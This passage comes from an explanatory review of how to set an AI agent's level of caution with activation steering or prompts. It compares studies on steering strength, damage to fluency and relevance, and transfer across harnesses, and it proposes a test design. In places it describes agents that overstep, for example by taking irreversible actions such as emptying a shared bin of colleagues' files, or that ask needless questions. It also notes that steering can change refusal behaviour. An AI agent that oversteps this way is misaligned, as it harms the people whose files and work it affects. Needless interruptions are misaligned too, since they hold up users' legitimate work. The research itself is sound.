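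No single factor would convert a steering strength tuned in chat into one for the agent, because steering had between 7% and 111% as much effect on Llama in the agent as in chat, depending on the strength. Pinto also tried to predict the shift for a new model, but the prediction failed. The operator would have to tune the strength in the harness where the agent will run, and presumably again when the harness changes. The study used small models and dummy tools, so the size of the shift in a commercial agent is unknown.

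### Turning the dial further

More steering doesn't always produce more of the intended behaviour. In *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, Bas and Novak (2025) steered an 8-billion-parameter Llama model toward 50 behaviours, from personality traits to punctuation habits, at strengths from 1 to 20. On average, the behaviour grew stronger, peaked at a low or moderate strength, and then weakened. Answers became less coherent and less relevant as the strength rose. If the strength were already past the peak, an operator who raised it to get more caution would get less, and the answers would also get worse.

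The peak depended on the behaviour. For personality traits, steering matched or slightly beat prompting, with an average score of 90.8 out of 100 against 87.9 for prompting. It did far worse at imitating public figures, scoring 51.4 against 89.1. Bas and Novak suggest that steering can adjust a disposition but can't supply knowledge. Caution is more like a disposition, so it may be one of the easier targets. However, Bas and Novak found no easy way to predict how well a vector would work. Its performance had almost no correlation with how well the examples used to build it separated the behaviour from its opposite ($r = -0.045$).

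Steered answers scored 44 out of 100 for relevance, compared with about 80 for prompted ones. The steered average may include strengths nobody would choose, which would make the comparison harsh on steering. Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) made a fairer comparison in *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, using a test suite called SteerScope. They ran each adjustable method across its range of strengths and plotted the intended effect against the average damage on eleven other measures, including fluency, maths, bias and truthfulness. They tested 23 methods, including prompting and fine-tuning, on the 2- and 9-billion-parameter versions of Gemma-2.

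Some activation steering methods had a stronger effect than a tailored prompt, but all of those did more damage. A-PSR raised the larger model's score for expressing the target concept by 1.30 on a scale from 0 to 2, with average normalised damage of 0.12. Steering may still be worth using when a prompt isn't strong enough, or when the operator needs finer adjustments than words allow, as in the lottery experiment by Fan and colleagues.

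Yang and colleagues also changed the language of the request. They combined scores for the concept ($C$), relevance ($I$) and fluency ($F$), each from 0 to 2, into one score:

$$O = \frac{3}{1/C + 1/I + 1/F}$$

If any of the three is 0, $O$ is also 0. They then compared how much steering improved this score in English and in four other languages. On the smaller model, tailored prompts kept all of their improvement outside English. A common steering method, which subtracts one set of average activations from another, kept only 46% of its improvement. Its responses expressed the concept as strongly as in English, but they lost 0.61 points of relevance instead of 0.27. An operator who checked only whether the agent still sounded cautious would miss this loss of relevance.

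SteerScope tested steering on general concepts rather than caution, and its models answered in chat without tools. The results still suggest checking an agent's ordinary work after steering it. Its safety behaviour is worth checking too, since Yang and colleagues cite earlier studies in which steering changed how readily models refused harmful requests. In *Representation Transitions Reveal Emerging Safety Risks in Multi-Turn LLM Agents*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) use activations only to detect trouble, then add a written reminder to the prompt.

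### Is there one caution to adjust?

A single dial for caution makes most sense if caution is one tendency that shows up across tasks. The best evidence for this comes from the memory experiment, in which Dabas and colleagues found that notes revealing a trait moved the activations of Llama-3.3-70B in the same direction as an explicit instruction to behave that way. In 66 cases where the notes had led to a worse setting, they steered against that direction and restored the right value in 49. They computed the direction for each case from other scenarios, so a direction found in one field, such as finance, could help correct a choice in another, such as healthcare.

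Other controls have also carried over to new situations. Training agents to ask questions helped with both databases and programming, steering tool calls worked on new tools, and the guard Safety Sentry kept most of its accuracy on an unfamiliar email system.

But Safety Sentry also asked more needless questions there at the same threshold. Pinto's vectors also worked in agents, but the midpoint of their effect moved. In these cases the control still pushed the agent in the right direction, but the same setting produced a different level of caution. An operator can manage that by retuning on a sample of the new work. The reversal between the two studies of overeager agents is more worrying because the order itself changed. But those studies compared whole harnesses, and the researchers changed the scoring along with the tasks, so the reversal isn't direct evidence that adjusting one control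 can have opposite effects in two situations.

The experiments on risk don't show whether a caution setting holds in new situations. Fan and colleagues' lottery and Okada and colleagues' predator game used the same model, but neither group tried its setting on the other's task. A model that turns down gambles with play money might still empty a shared bin if it doesn't recognise the deletion as a gamble. Steering it to dislike risk would not give it the information that the bin contains colleagues' files.

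A good caution setting should also make the agent ask more when the stakes are higher, as the ask-or-act rule does. If it raises the rate of questions equally for minor and irreversible actions, the user gets more interruptions but little extra safety on the irreversible ones.

### A test that could decide

To settle this question, researchers could tune one model to three levels of caution on one set of tasks and then freeze the settings. They would test each setting on the original tasks and again with each of four changes made separately: different wording, a different kind of task, a different harness, and a memory full of irrelevant notes. They would do this once with instructions and once with steering, using the same scoring rules throughout.

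Each run would contain one harmful step that the agent should ask about first and one harmless step that it should take without asking. Half the harmful steps would be easy to undo and half irreversible, to show whether the agent asks only about the irreversible ones. The researchers would also record how often the agent finished the task, since steering can make it worse at ordinary work.

Each setting would need about 430 runs in each condition to distinguish an overstepping rate of 5% from one of 10%, at a 5% significance level and 80% power. With three settings and five conditions, that is about 6,500 runs for each type of control, fewer than either study of overeager agents used.

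If both error rates stayed close to their original values after every change, an operator could tune a setting once and rely on it. If the rates moved but the three settings kept their order, the settings would still be useful, but the operator would have to retune them for each harness and type of work. If the agent sometimes overstepped more on the most cautious setting than on the least cautious one, the operator would do better to remove its permission to empty the bin.
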